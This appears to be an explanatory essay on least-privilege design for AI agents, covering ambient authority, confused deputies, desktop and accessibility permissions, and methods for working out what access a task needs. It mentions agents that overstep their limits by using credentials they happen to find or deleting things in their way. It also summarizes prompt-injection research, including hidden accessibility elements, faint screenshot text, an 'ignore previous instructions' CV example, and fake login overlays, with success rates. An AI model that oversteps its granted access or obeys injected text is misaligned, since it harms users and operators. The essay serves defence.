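# Least-privilege design for AI agent workloads: removing unneeded device and interface access while keeping the task working

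## Least privilege, and why AI agents make it harder

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or user should get only the access its job requires. It is much older than AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. The model itself produces only text, so an agent can affect files, accounts or machines only through access that somebody gave it.

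An agent might read the invoices in one folder, write a table of totals and send the table to one internal service. If somebody installs it on a staff laptop under an ordinary account, it can probably also read the employee's mail, use saved passwords and reach most of the internet. The agent doesn't need any of this extra access to process the invoices. Least-privilege design removes it while keeping the task working.

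### Two principles from 1975

The standard statement of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of their eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which Levchenko reprinted for computer security students in *Principles* (2017).

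Their main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than to stop attackers. Least privilege also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. The course notes *Access Control and Authorization* add a time limit: a subject should hold a right only for as long as it needs it. For example, an invoice agent that runs only on the first of the month doesn't need a password on the fifteenth.

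The companion principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Access starts at none, and the rules list what is allowed. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If the operator of the invoice agent lists the folders it may open and forgets one it needs, the job fails on the first morning and somebody fixes the list. If the operator instead lists the folders it may *not* open and forgets payroll, the job runs normally and nobody has a reason to check whether the agent can open payroll.

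In arguing for small protection mechanisms, Saltzer and Schroeder also observe that normal use will not reveal an unwanted access path, because it rarely includes attempts at improper access. If an agent produces a hundred correct tables of totals, that is no evidence that the payroll folder is out of its reach. Someone has to test that separately by trying to open the folder.

### Permission, authority and access

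Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer system. For an agent, the definition must also include any channel through which the agent can perceive or change something outside the model, such as the network, the screen, the keyboard and other programs' windows. A permission is a rule that allows a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it.

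Authority is what a program can bring about, whether directly or through other programs. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate how it differs from permission with two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not, but Alice can send messages to Bob and uses them to pass on copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to.

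The invoice agent could easily be in Bob's position. Its one network permission covers a single internal service. If that service forwards whatever it receives to outside suppliers, the agent can send text outside the company, even though its permission list is short and no rule grants it internet access.

Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is about permission or authority, and they think the difference is enormous. Authority is surely what matters for limiting harm, but it is harder to work out because it depends on the behavior of every program along the way. Looking only at the arrangement of permissions gives a cautious bound, which Miller and Shapiro describe as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Both notions had only informal definitions until *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones.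 In practice, an operator removes permissions, because those are what the system lets them remove, and then has to ask how much authority is left.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most programs inherit their permissions rather than requesting them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. On Unix, for example, a program presents no credential when it asks to open a file.

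Miller and Shapiro point out that the card game Solitaire only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the ordinary operating systems of 2003, however, it ran with all of its user's permissions, so it could read the user's email and sell parts of it. This required no bug, because each operating system was working as specified.

Ambient authority also makes it possible to trick a non-malicious program into misusing its access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the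 destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given request. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. In his account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody later granted the compiler more access.

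Tymshare patched the system with a call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a file name alone would give it no access. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different, which supports the view that capabilities are a real change of design.

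### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent has a harness, the ordinary program that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe how this loop works in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. When an event arrives, such as a message or a scheduled trigger, the harness assembles a prompt from the request, descriptions of the available tools and any stored memory, and puts it at the head of a list of messages. The model reads the list and produces an output. If that output is a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool and appends the result to the list, and the model reads the whole list again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

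In one turn of the loop, the invoice agent might ask to open an invoice, and the text of that invoice is then added to the list, which already holds the operator's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context in this way.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. An invoice could similarly contain an instruction for the agent to send the whole folder somewhere else.

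In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, but language models don't separate the two. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", according to an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) returns to Hardy's idea and proposes treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

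*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the confused deputy comparison to coding agents, which act for both the person who installed them and whatever outside text they last retrieved, under a single ambient identity. The term also covers legitimate users who ask for too much. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user is not. For example, an employee who may not open the salary database can get data from it by asking an agent that has access, without any prompt injection.

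*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt that a filter could simply strip instructions out of what an agent reads. Agents often should change course because of what they read. A tool's documentation has to change an agent's behavior, or the agent could never learn to use the tool. An agent summarizing a bug report may rightly decide to read a second report that the first one depends on. Attacks use the same mechanism as this useful behavior, and differ from it in where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

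In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the same official advises reducing the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a fix, and adds that language models may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Least privilege reduces the impact. An invoice agent with no outbound access cannot send the folder to a stranger, even if it follows malicious instructions in an invoice.

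### Errors and unwanted routes

Hostile input and honest error can both cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with error. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that an agent may delete the wrong files or clear a production database by accident, but he worries more that someone will hide malicious instructions in what it reads.

The model itself can also choose a route that nobody wanted. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes what it calls overeager behavior, in which an agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something it judged to be in the way. Anthropic notes that this is hard to catch because each action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

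Removing access protects against attacks, mistakes and overeager shortcuts without anyone having to tell them apart, because a password that is not on the machine can't be used in any of them. Telling the model to leave the password alone is much weaker protection. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of improper requests, attackers can still exploit the remaining 1%.

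However, least privilege does not prevent harm that an agent can do with the access its job requires. An invoice containing malicious instructions, for example, can still cause the agent to report a false total through the channel its operator approved.

### One model, many possible programs

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent's needs are harder to write down than an ordinary program's, which makes least privilege harder to apply. An Android app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can analyze the code to check whether the app's stated purpose requires them. With an agent there is "no fixed program to analyze", since the model in effect writes a new program for each request. The same model could total invoices today and book flights or administer a server tomorrow, with no change to its code.

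Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track work, that the job is finished. The agent needs permission to open that issue and write in the comment box, and no other access to the user's session. Nobody could have written a rule this narrow before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the rule has to change. The operator can wipe the agent's context and write a new rule from scratch, which is safe but discards everything the agent had learned. The operator can instead revise the rule while the context holds text from strangers, but nobody has a secure general method for doing that.

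Command shells already pose this problem. A shell runs whatever anyone types into it, and its code doesn't show what access it will need. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the harness to the kernel, the core of the system, which decides what each request may reach. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their principle for users as well as programs. A user's access depends on their job, so an accountant gets the access that accounting requires. An agent's job is its workload, which is the defined set of tasks it is deployed to do, with the criteria by which each counts as done.

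Least privilege is therefore harder to apply to an agent when its workload is harder to specify in advance. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file with the same result but need different access. The command `cp` receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file its user might name. With `cat`, the shell can open both files beforehand and pass them to the command, so `cat` needs only those two open files.

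The invoice agent is close to `cat` because its operator knows the folder, the table's format and the service's address before the agent starts. The operator can therefore withhold everything else, for instance by running the agent in a container. The model could do many other tasks, but this workload contains only one, so the argument from many possible programs is weak here.

Even an agent with a fixed job can need different tools from one run to the next. Pirch and colleagues found that a written skill, a set of instructions for doing a particular kind of task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the surrounding context, the model and the task. For example, an agent that processes invoices might extract all the text with a simple tool one month, but need software that reads images the next month because a supplier sent a scan. The operator can reduce this variation by offering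 fewer tools, but still has to look at more than one run to estimate what access the agent needs.

A general coding assistant is much closer to `cp`. On Monday a developer asks it to repair a failing test, which requires access to one directory. On Tuesday the developer asks it to upgrade a library, which requires network access. On Wednesday it has to find out why the live service crashed, and it needs a credential to read the logs. Access broad enough for the whole week would include nearly everything the developer can access, and the assistant wouldn't need most of it on any given day.

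The argument applies almost fully here. An operator can still remove access that no coding task would need, such as access to the microphone or the payroll folder. Beyond that, somebody has to set access rules for each task as it arrives, and Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting such rules automatically as an open research problem. The developer could instead be asked to approve each step, but Willison thinks this clearly will not produce safe behavior, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps get tired of reading what they approve.

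## What desktop automation and accessibility interfaces let an agent see and do

An operator has to know what access an agent has before removing what the task doesn't need. An agent on an ordinary computer may have any of the following.

| Access | What the agent can perceive | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Everything on display, including other programs' windows and notifications | Nothing |
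| Keyboard and mouse input | Nothing from sending input; everything the user types, if the agent can also listen to input | Anything the user could do by hand |
| Accessibility tree | The names, types and contents of controls in other programs' windows, sometimes including text that isn't on the screen | Buttons, fields and menus in those windows |
| Clipboard | Whatever the user last copied, which may be a password | What the user pastes next |
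| Camera | The user and the room | Nothing, apart from the direction of a camera that can turn |
| Microphone | Speech and other sound nearby | Nothing |
| Files | The contents of every file it can read | The contents of every file it can write, including settings and scripts that run later |
| Network | Replies from every server it can reach | Data on those servers; it can also send out anything it has read |
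| Devices | Data from USB drives, phones, scanners and other hardware | What that hardware stores, prints or does |
| Local sockets (connections between programs on one machine) | Replies from background programs | Whatever those programs do on request, such as starting other programs |
| Credentials | Everything in the accounts they open | Those accounts, possibly from any machine |

The permissions in the table overlap. An agent with no permission to open the mail folder can still read mail shown on the screen. An agent that controls the keyboard can open a terminal window and type commands, which gives it most of the user's files, network access and saved credentials. Input control is therefore usually one of the broadest permissions in the table, even though sending input reveals nothing by itself.

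The invoice agent needs only one folder, one network address and perhaps a credential for the internal service. It doesn't need the screen. But some office programs can be operated only through their windows, so an agent that works with them needs desktop automation, which means using software to control a graphical desktop. The agent can work from screenshots or from the operating system's description of the windows.

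### Working from screenshots

Suppose that the internal service accepted totals only through a form in a desktop program. An agent that works from screenshots would fill in the form like this:

1. The harness captures the screen as an image.
2. It sends the image to the model, together with the task and a record of earlier steps.
3. The model replies with one action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates or some text to type.
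4. The harness turns the action into simulated mouse or keyboard events, which the operating system handles much as if a person had made them.
5. The harness captures the screen again, and the loop continues.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially the same loop in agents that operate an Android phone from a PC. The harness may first draw numbered boxes around the buttons so the model can answer with a number instead of estimating coordinates.

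Nothing in this loop restricts the agent to the form. The screenshot covers every visible window, so if a message from the personnel department pops up, its text also goes to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. A click goes to whatever is at its coordinates when it arrives, so if a dialog has opened there, the agent presses a button in the dialog.

An agent can do all this without any software on the machine it operates. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a toolkit built from three off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $30 in total. The toolkit receives the machine's screen through a video cable and plugs in as an ordinary USB keyboard and mouse. Macs and Windows machines displayed a keyboard setup window, which Bigham could dismiss or ignore. Android displayed a permission request for screen mirroring, and the iPhone needed two changes in its accessibility settings.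 In informal tests on all four systems, agents could complete some steps of everyday tasks, such as opening a new note.

An operator who connects a machine's USB and video ports to an agent gives the agent access to the screen and keyboard. The machine's permission settings for automation software do not restrict this access.

### Working from the accessibility tree

Operating systems provide accessibility APIs so that screen readers and similar aids can read and operate other programs' windows. Each program describes its window as a tree of elements. For example, a window might contain a form, which contains a field and a button. Each element has a role (such as "button"), a name, a current value and a position.

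*LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) presents a Windows prototype that gives this tree to a language model. The prototype reads the tree of the front window and reduces it to a short list in which every element has an identifier, such as A2. The model receives the list with the user's goal and returns a single action, such as typing a total into A2. The prototype checks that the action is allowed, carries it out and reads the tree again.

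Taking one action at a time prevents the model from writing a long script based on guesses about what the program will do. Thota also found that the model needs an explicit "finished" action, or it may keep retyping or adding text. The prototype can also look up which element is at a given point on the screen to confirm that a planned click will hit the intended button.

A list of interface elements is shorter than a screenshot and gives exact positions. Thota offers case studies, such as writing text in Notepad, but only a plan for measuring success, speed and cost against screenshots, so the size of the advantage remains unclear.

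Accessibility trees also have many gaps. Bigham cites studies that found at least one error in the accessibility information of more than 90% of the iOS screens, Android screens and web pages they examined. If a programmer forgot to name the "Send" button, the tree may contain only an unnamed button, and the agent needs a screenshot to find out what the button does. Some agents therefore use both the tree and screenshots, so their operators have to grant both kinds of access.

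The tree can also contain text that a person looking at the screen would not see. Some of this text is legitimate, such as a spoken label for an icon, but a program can also put text in the tree and deliberately keep it off the screen.

### The grants on macOS and Windows

On macOS, the user grants desktop access to one program at a time in the system settings. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions*, part of the documentation for an agent program with a Mac app, explains that macOS keeps four permissions separate:

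- Accessibility, for reading and operating other programs' windows
- Event Posting, for sending simulated input
- input listening, for receiving what the user types and clicks
- Screen Recording, for capturing the screen

An operator can grant an agent Screen Recording alone, which lets it watch a program and report what happens but not click anything. Camera access requires a separate permission, and macOS may also ask before a program reads the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders. Since macOS 15, a background service may need permission to reach other machines on the local network.

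The Accessibility permission gives an agent the same access to every window it covers. A user who grants it so that the agent can fill in an accounting form also lets the agent operate the mail program and the browser.

UI Automation, the Windows accessibility API, arranges the elements of most desktop programs in one tree, with the desktop at the root and every program's windows below it. An ordinary program can read this tree, capture the screen and send simulated input without any equivalent of the macOS permission dialogs.

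Windows limits desktop automation mainly by privilege level. An ordinary program can't send input to a program that runs as administrator, unless it is a signed accessibility program in a protected folder. This protects administrative tools from the agent but not the employee's mail, because the mail program normally runs at the same level as the agent. Windows has no setting that turns off this access, so the operator has to run the agent somewhere else, such as in a virtual machine with only the accounting program on its desktop.

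### Linux under X11 and Wayland

On Linux, what an agent can see and do depends on the display system. Under X11, the older one, programs draw their windows through a display server. This server normally lets any program the user runs copy the whole screen, read keystrokes meant for other windows and send simulated input, all without showing a permission dialog. To keep an agent off an X11 desktop, the operator has to prevent it from connecting to the display server.

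Wayland, the newer system, gives each program only its own windows and the input directed at them. A program that needs more access generally has to go through a portal, a service that can show the user a dialog. The screen-sharing portal typically lets the user choose between one window and a whole monitor. A separate remote-desktop portal handles simulated input. An operator could share only the accounting form's window, which fits the task much better than sharing the full screen.

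Wayland's protection has some gaps. Programs written for X11 run in a Wayland session through a compatibility server, where they can still spy on one another. Some Wayland desktops also offer interfaces that let programs capture the screen without a portal. A program with write access to the device file `/dev/uinput` can bypass Wayland altogether by creating a virtual keyboard, whose keystrokes reach the active window like any others.

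Linux programs publish their accessibility trees through AT-SPI, an interface that bypasses the display system and runs over a message bus, which passes messages between programs. An ordinary program in the user's session can connect to this bus, read other programs' windows and press their buttons without going through a portal.

Moving an agent from X11 to Wayland removes its free access to the screen and keystrokes, but not its access to the accessibility tree. To remove that too, an operator has to withhold the accessibility bus. The operator should also check whether the agent can write to `/dev/uinput`. Ordinary users often can't, but someone may have granted write access for an automation tool.

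### Why desktop grants are coarse

Each macOS permission names a program, but that program may not be the one the user has in mind. According to OpenClaw, macOS ties a grant to a program's code signature, identifier and location on disk. Many agents are written in JavaScript, which outside a browser commonly runs inside a shared program called `node`. When a user starts an agent this way, macOS may ask for permission on behalf of `node` rather than the agent.

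If the user grants Accessibility permission to `node`, any JavaScript package launched through the same copy of `node` may inherit control of the desktop, which is another case of ambient authority. For example, an employee might grant the permission for an agent and later install a small file-renaming tool. That tool could then operate the employee's mail program, although nobody decided that it should.

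OpenClaw advises granting the Accessibility permission to a signed app with its own identity, and removing the `node` entry if the user has already approved it. The local-network permission has a similar problem, since its entry is often `node` too.

Because macOS ties grants to a precise app identity, it may treat a rebuilt unsigned app as a new program and forget its grants. OpenClaw also notes that an Accessibility entry can still look enabled when it belongs to an older build. The settings page is therefore only a rough guide to what an agent can currently do.

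Desktop permissions are also coarse. Alpert (2025) points out in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank account and the file of cloud credentials. Separate user accounts form a boundary, but in practice people do all their work in one. The user also has to turn off most protections, such as the screen-recording prompt, for an agent to operate the computer.

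Alpert prefers virtual machines, and browsers that would let a user choose which sites an agent may enter. In companies, she thinks agents should have their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the person who started them. All of these remedies set the boundary outside the desktop's permission list. I think that is right for any operator who can manage it, because no setting in that list can limit an agent to the accounting form alone.

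### Android's accessibility services and the limits on agents

On Android, an accessibility service is an app that the user switches on in the settings. According to The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026), it can then run in the background, intercept events from other apps' screens and operate those apps for the user. Banking malware relies on this access to transfer money, record keystrokes and grant itself further permissions once someone has tricked the user into enabling the service.

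An accessibility service also receives text entered by other software, including an agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five Android agents, each of which had to enter a payee's name in a calendar. A malicious accessibility service captured the name in all 20 trials with each agent. They add that the interface exposes the contents of password fields in plain text.

*Use of the AccessibilityService API* now prohibits apps in Google's app store from using this interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which is close to a definition of an agent. The policy still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. It also allows autonomous functions in verified accessibility tools if they serve the tool's core purpose of helping people with disabilities. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some users with motor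 impairments.

Google's *Preview* presents the rule as a clarification from October 2025, effective January 28, 2026. Google says it is concerned that autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The same store policy applies least privilege by requiring developers to use a narrower interface instead of the accessibility API whenever one will do the job.

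A store rule depends on Google's reviewers to catch violations. Android 17 adds a technical block, which The Hacker News reported on October 2, 2026. When the user turns on Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, only verified accessibility tools can use accessibility services. Automation tools, launchers and customization apps that rely on these services lose functions in this mode, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*.

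Android also has a more selective control. An app can flag part of its screen as sensitive so that Android can withhold that part from potentially malicious services, according to Android Developers, Google's site for programmers. A bank can protect its payment screen this way while the rest of the phone stays open to automation. But the app's programmers decide what to mark, so an operator can't use the flag to restrict an agent in somebody else's app.

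Competition law, by contrast, can require broader access. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let rival AI assistants perform actions in Android apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The Commission objects that Google's own AI services have full access while competitors' services don't. Google replied that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass important security checks, and the Commission says its measures include safeguards. Google's security worry is reasonable given the malware, but Google also benefits commercially from keeping rivals out.

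In a test version of Android, Google has also added a dashboard that tracks the agents on a phone (Mehta, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*). The dashboard helps users notice a forgotten agent, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can access.

None of these accessibility rules restricts Zhang and colleagues' five agents, which run on a PC and control the phone through Android Debug Bridge. This developer interface can capture the screen and send input once the user has enabled debugging. An operator who removes an agent's accessibility service should therefore turn off debugging too.

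### Accessibility text as a route for prompt injection

An agent that reads other programs' windows also reads whatever strangers have put in them. In *Not an A11y* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads to successful prompt injection on Android. They used two agent frameworks that rely mainly on the accessibility tree, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and ran each with two openly available models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

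The agent received an ordinary task, such as summarizing a grocery list or reporting a contact's details. The researchers had placed an instruction somewhere the agent would read it, such as a notification, a web page, a calendar entry or the note itself. In eight of the nine attack types, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer. This is harmless but unrelated to the user's task, so it's a good test of whether an outsider can redirect the agent.

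One type of attack used an element that was in the accessibility tree but not visible on the screen. In another, the researchers altered a guide to using an app that MobileRun consults when it plans, which involved neither the screen nor the tree. They ran 340 trials with MobileRun and 80 with Mobile-Use, five for each combination of attack, model and configuration.

| Framework and model | Attack succeeded (average over attack types) | Agent took at least one unauthorized step | Hidden-element attack succeeded |
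|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 54% | 56% | 65% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 15% | 28% | 40% |

Only MobileRun was tested against the altered guide, which succeeded every time, so including it makes MobileRun look somewhat worse in comparison. Without it, the average success rate against MobileRun falls to 80% with Gemma and 49% with Qwen. The model clearly affects the results, and so does the framework, at least with Qwen.

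The attack that used a hidden element is the most relevant result for accessibility access, because a person watching the screen could not have noticed it. The other attacks mostly used text that a person could also have found on the phone, so they show that these agents obey text from strangers, but not that the accessibility tree caused the problem.

Deivasigamani and colleagues also ran MobileRun with screenshots added to the tree. With Gemma, the attack success rate rose from 85% to 90% in the simpler of MobileRun's two modes and fell from 89% to 62% in the mode with a separate planning step. With Qwen, it fell from 55% to 43% in the simpler mode and from 58% to 51% in the planning mode. A screenshot could reveal that an element isn't on display, but the agents didn't reliably use screenshots to check this. No configuration used screenshots alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether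 removing the tree would have helped.

The numbers are rough because each configuration had only five trials, so the 40% for hidden text in Mobile-Use with Qwen means two successes. The researchers tested phones from one manufacturer and no commercial models, and they warn that leftover state from one trial may have affected the next. They propose that agents track where each piece of text came from and compare the tree with the visible screen, but they haven't tested these defenses.

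Screenshots can also contain text that people can't see. Zhang and colleagues studied five agents that work mainly from screenshots and found each vulnerable to at least six of their seven attacks, with 20 trials per attack. Some of the attacks hid text by making it too faint for people to see or by placing it where the edge of the display covers it. Six vision models read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. Another attack showed a fake login window over a real app, and all five agents entered the user's credentials every time.

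The faint-text test measured whether a model could read the words, which is easier than getting an agent to obey them. It still shows that an agent working from screenshots can see text that its user doesn't. Removing the accessibility tree stops the agent from reading hidden elements through it, but an operator who replaces it with screenshots exposes the agent to text too faint for the user to notice. If the task needs neither, removing both is better.

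### The accessibility tree inside the browser

An agent without access to the operating system's accessibility interface may still be able to read an accessibility tree, mainly through a browser. To display a web page, a browser turns the page's code into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). From the DOM and the page's styling, it can build an accessibility tree with the role, name and state of each element. A screen reader normally gets this tree through the operating system's accessibility API, but automation software can get it directly from the browser.

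Debugging and automation programs control Chrome through its DevTools Protocol. The protocol's `Accessibility.getFullAXTree` command returns a page's accessibility tree over a direct connection to the browser, without using the operating system's accessibility API.

Playwright, a widely used browser-automation library, can run a script inside the page that works out the roles and names of elements from the DOM, and give the result to an agent as text. This doesn't require the browser's own accessibility tree. Thota's prototype also handles web pages separately from desktop programs, using browser automation for web pages and UI Automation for Windows programs.

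An operator can run a browser agent in a container (a group of processes with its own view of files, network and devices) that has no screen and no accessibility bus. The agent can still list the buttons and fields on any page it opens, read their contents and click them, but it can no longer access windows outside its browser, such as the mail program's.

An operator who also wants to remove the web page's accessibility tree has to withhold the automation connection to the browser. Blocking only the command that returns the tree achieves little, because an agent that can run scripts in the page can read the DOM and rebuild most of the tree. A narrower option is to let the harness keep the connection and offer the model only specific tools, such as one that fills in a particular form.

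An agent that works entirely on web pages can therefore often read and operate them without the operating system's Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, so the operator can remove both. What the agent can reach then depends mainly on which accounts the browser is logged in to. With the employee's everyday browser profile, the agent may be able to open their mail and their bank account. If the internal service had a web form for the invoice totals, a fresh profile logged in to only that service would be enough.

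## How to find out what access a task needs

A browser profile with a single login is enough for some tasks but not others, so an operator has to work out what a task needs before removing access.

### What counts as required access

A set of access is sufficient if the agent meets the workload's criteria with that set and nothing else. It is required access if it is sufficient and removing any part of it would make the agent fail those criteria. An agent can succeed one day and fail the next with the same access, so the criteria should include a success rate, such as correct totals in 99 runs out of 100.

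A task can have several such sets. Suppose the internal service accepts invoice totals through either an API or a form in a desktop program. The agent needs a network connection and a credential to use the API, or the screen and simulated input to use the form. Each set is sufficient and neither contains the other, so both meet the definition. But access to the screen and simulated input also lets the agent operate every other program on that desktop. An operator who removes items one at a time until the task breaks could end up with either set, so it helps to compare the routes first.

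The access a task needs also depends on what counts as completing it. If the agent must report a total for every invoice, including scanned ones, it needs a program that recognizes text in images, unless it may set scans aside for a clerk. If the auditors want a copy of every table, the agent needs write access to an archive. Somebody has to make these business decisions before anyone can write the access list.

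*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a similar definition to train models. It gives each task a "sufficient-authority envelope" and penalizes the model only for privilege it uses beyond that envelope. This may teach a model to use less access, but the operator still has to remove access the task doesn't need.

### The invoice workload

Suppose the operator starts with a ready-made container image, the package of programs and files a container starts from. The image is meant for agents that operate a computer, so it includes a Linux desktop, a browser, tools that simulate keyboard and mouse input, and an accessibility bus.

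The invoices arrive as PDFs each month. The job is done when the table of totals has one row per invoice, every total matches its invoice and the service confirms receipt. The operator can derive the required access by going through the steps:

1. To read the invoices, the agent needs read access to the folder and a program that extracts text from PDFs, along with that program's libraries.
2. To write the table, it needs write access to one output folder, and possibly to a temporary folder.
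3. To send the table, it needs a connection to the service, a way to look up the service's address, the certificates for checking the service's identity, and a credential that allows it to submit totals.

The harness also has to connect to the model, often over the internet. If the harness runs in the same container as the tools, the container needs that connection too. The operator can avoid this by running the harness outside the container. Octopus Deploy, which sells software-deployment tools, quotes Anthropic, Red Hat and OpenAI describing this kind of separation.

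None of the three steps involves the desktop, the browser, the input tools or the accessibility bus, so all four are candidates for removal. But this reasoning could be wrong. The PDF program might use fonts that came with the desktop, or start the browser in the background to draw a page. The operator will find out only by running the job without these components.

### Needed, used, useful and installed

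It's easy to confuse what a task needs with what happens to be in the image or what the agent used last time. In the invoice agent's image, these could differ as follows:

| Program or interface | Installed | Used in a typical run | Useful | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF text extractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text recognition for scans | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only if the agent must handle scans |
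| Browser | Yes | Sometimes, to look at an invoice's layout | Yes | No |
| Accessibility bus | Yes | Yes, if the browser connects to it on starting | No | No |
| Input-simulation tools | Yes | No | No | No |

The contents of a container image are a poor guide to what a task needs. Stony Brook University's *About Confine* notes that most containers start with all the programs and files of a Linux distribution, and that users may not know which ones their application requires.

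A record of what an agent used is better evidence, but it can include access the agent didn't need. Agents can also choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, which *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies. *SkillScope* (2026) replays tasks to check whether each of the agent's actions was necessary. An operator could check whether the agent needs the browser by repeating last month's job without it and comparing the tables.

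### Reading the code

One way to find out what a program needs is to analyze its code and the code of every library it loads. Researchers have developed this method mainly for system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Linux's seccomp feature can block chosen system calls. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Docker, a widely used container platform, blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls by default.

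In 2020, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Confine*, presented a tool that writes a stricter filter for each container. It works like this:

1. Start the container and record which programs it launches in the first 30 seconds.
2. List the functions that those programs and their libraries import from the standard C library.
3. Look up which system calls each function can make, using a map built from the C library's source code.
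4. Add the system calls that programs make directly, and the ones Docker itself needs.
5. Block all the others.

Of the 150 images tested, 146 ran successfully with their filters. For more than half of the images, the filter blocked at least 145 of the kernel's 326 system calls.

Code analysis tends to allow more system calls than a task needs, because it includes every call that the code might make. For the web server Nginx, Confine allowed 160 system calls, while another team had observed only 76 by recording runs. Some of the other 84 are probably calls that Nginx makes in rare situations, and others may belong to code that never runs in a given deployment, but the analysis can't tell these apart.

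If a container starts a monthly reporting program after the first 30 seconds, Confine also misses that program unless the user adds it to the list.

Code analysis overestimates a task's access needs far more when an agent does the task. When a container runs a Python script, Confine analyzes the Python interpreter, so the filter has to allow whatever the interpreter might do for any script. Giving an agent a command shell has the same effect. The operator can make code analysis useful again by replacing the shell with a few narrow tools, such as one that extracts text and one that submits a table, and analyzing those tools.

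A list of system calls is too coarse to describe most of the access the invoice agent needs. Opening an invoice and opening a payroll file use the same call, so a filter that allows one normally allows the other. The operator needs separate lists for files, network addresses and credentials, but can draw them up using the same methods.

### Recording runs

The operator can instead run the workload, record what it uses and allow only that. This tends to give a shorter list, but it omits any access the task needs that the recorded runs didn't use.

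Ghavamnia and colleagues give an example from Nginx. When its cache is full, Nginx deletes old files with a system call that it makes nowhere else in normal operation. A longer recording won't include this call unless the test requests enough files to fill the cache. A filter based on a recording that missed the call would work until the cache filled up, and then block the deletion.

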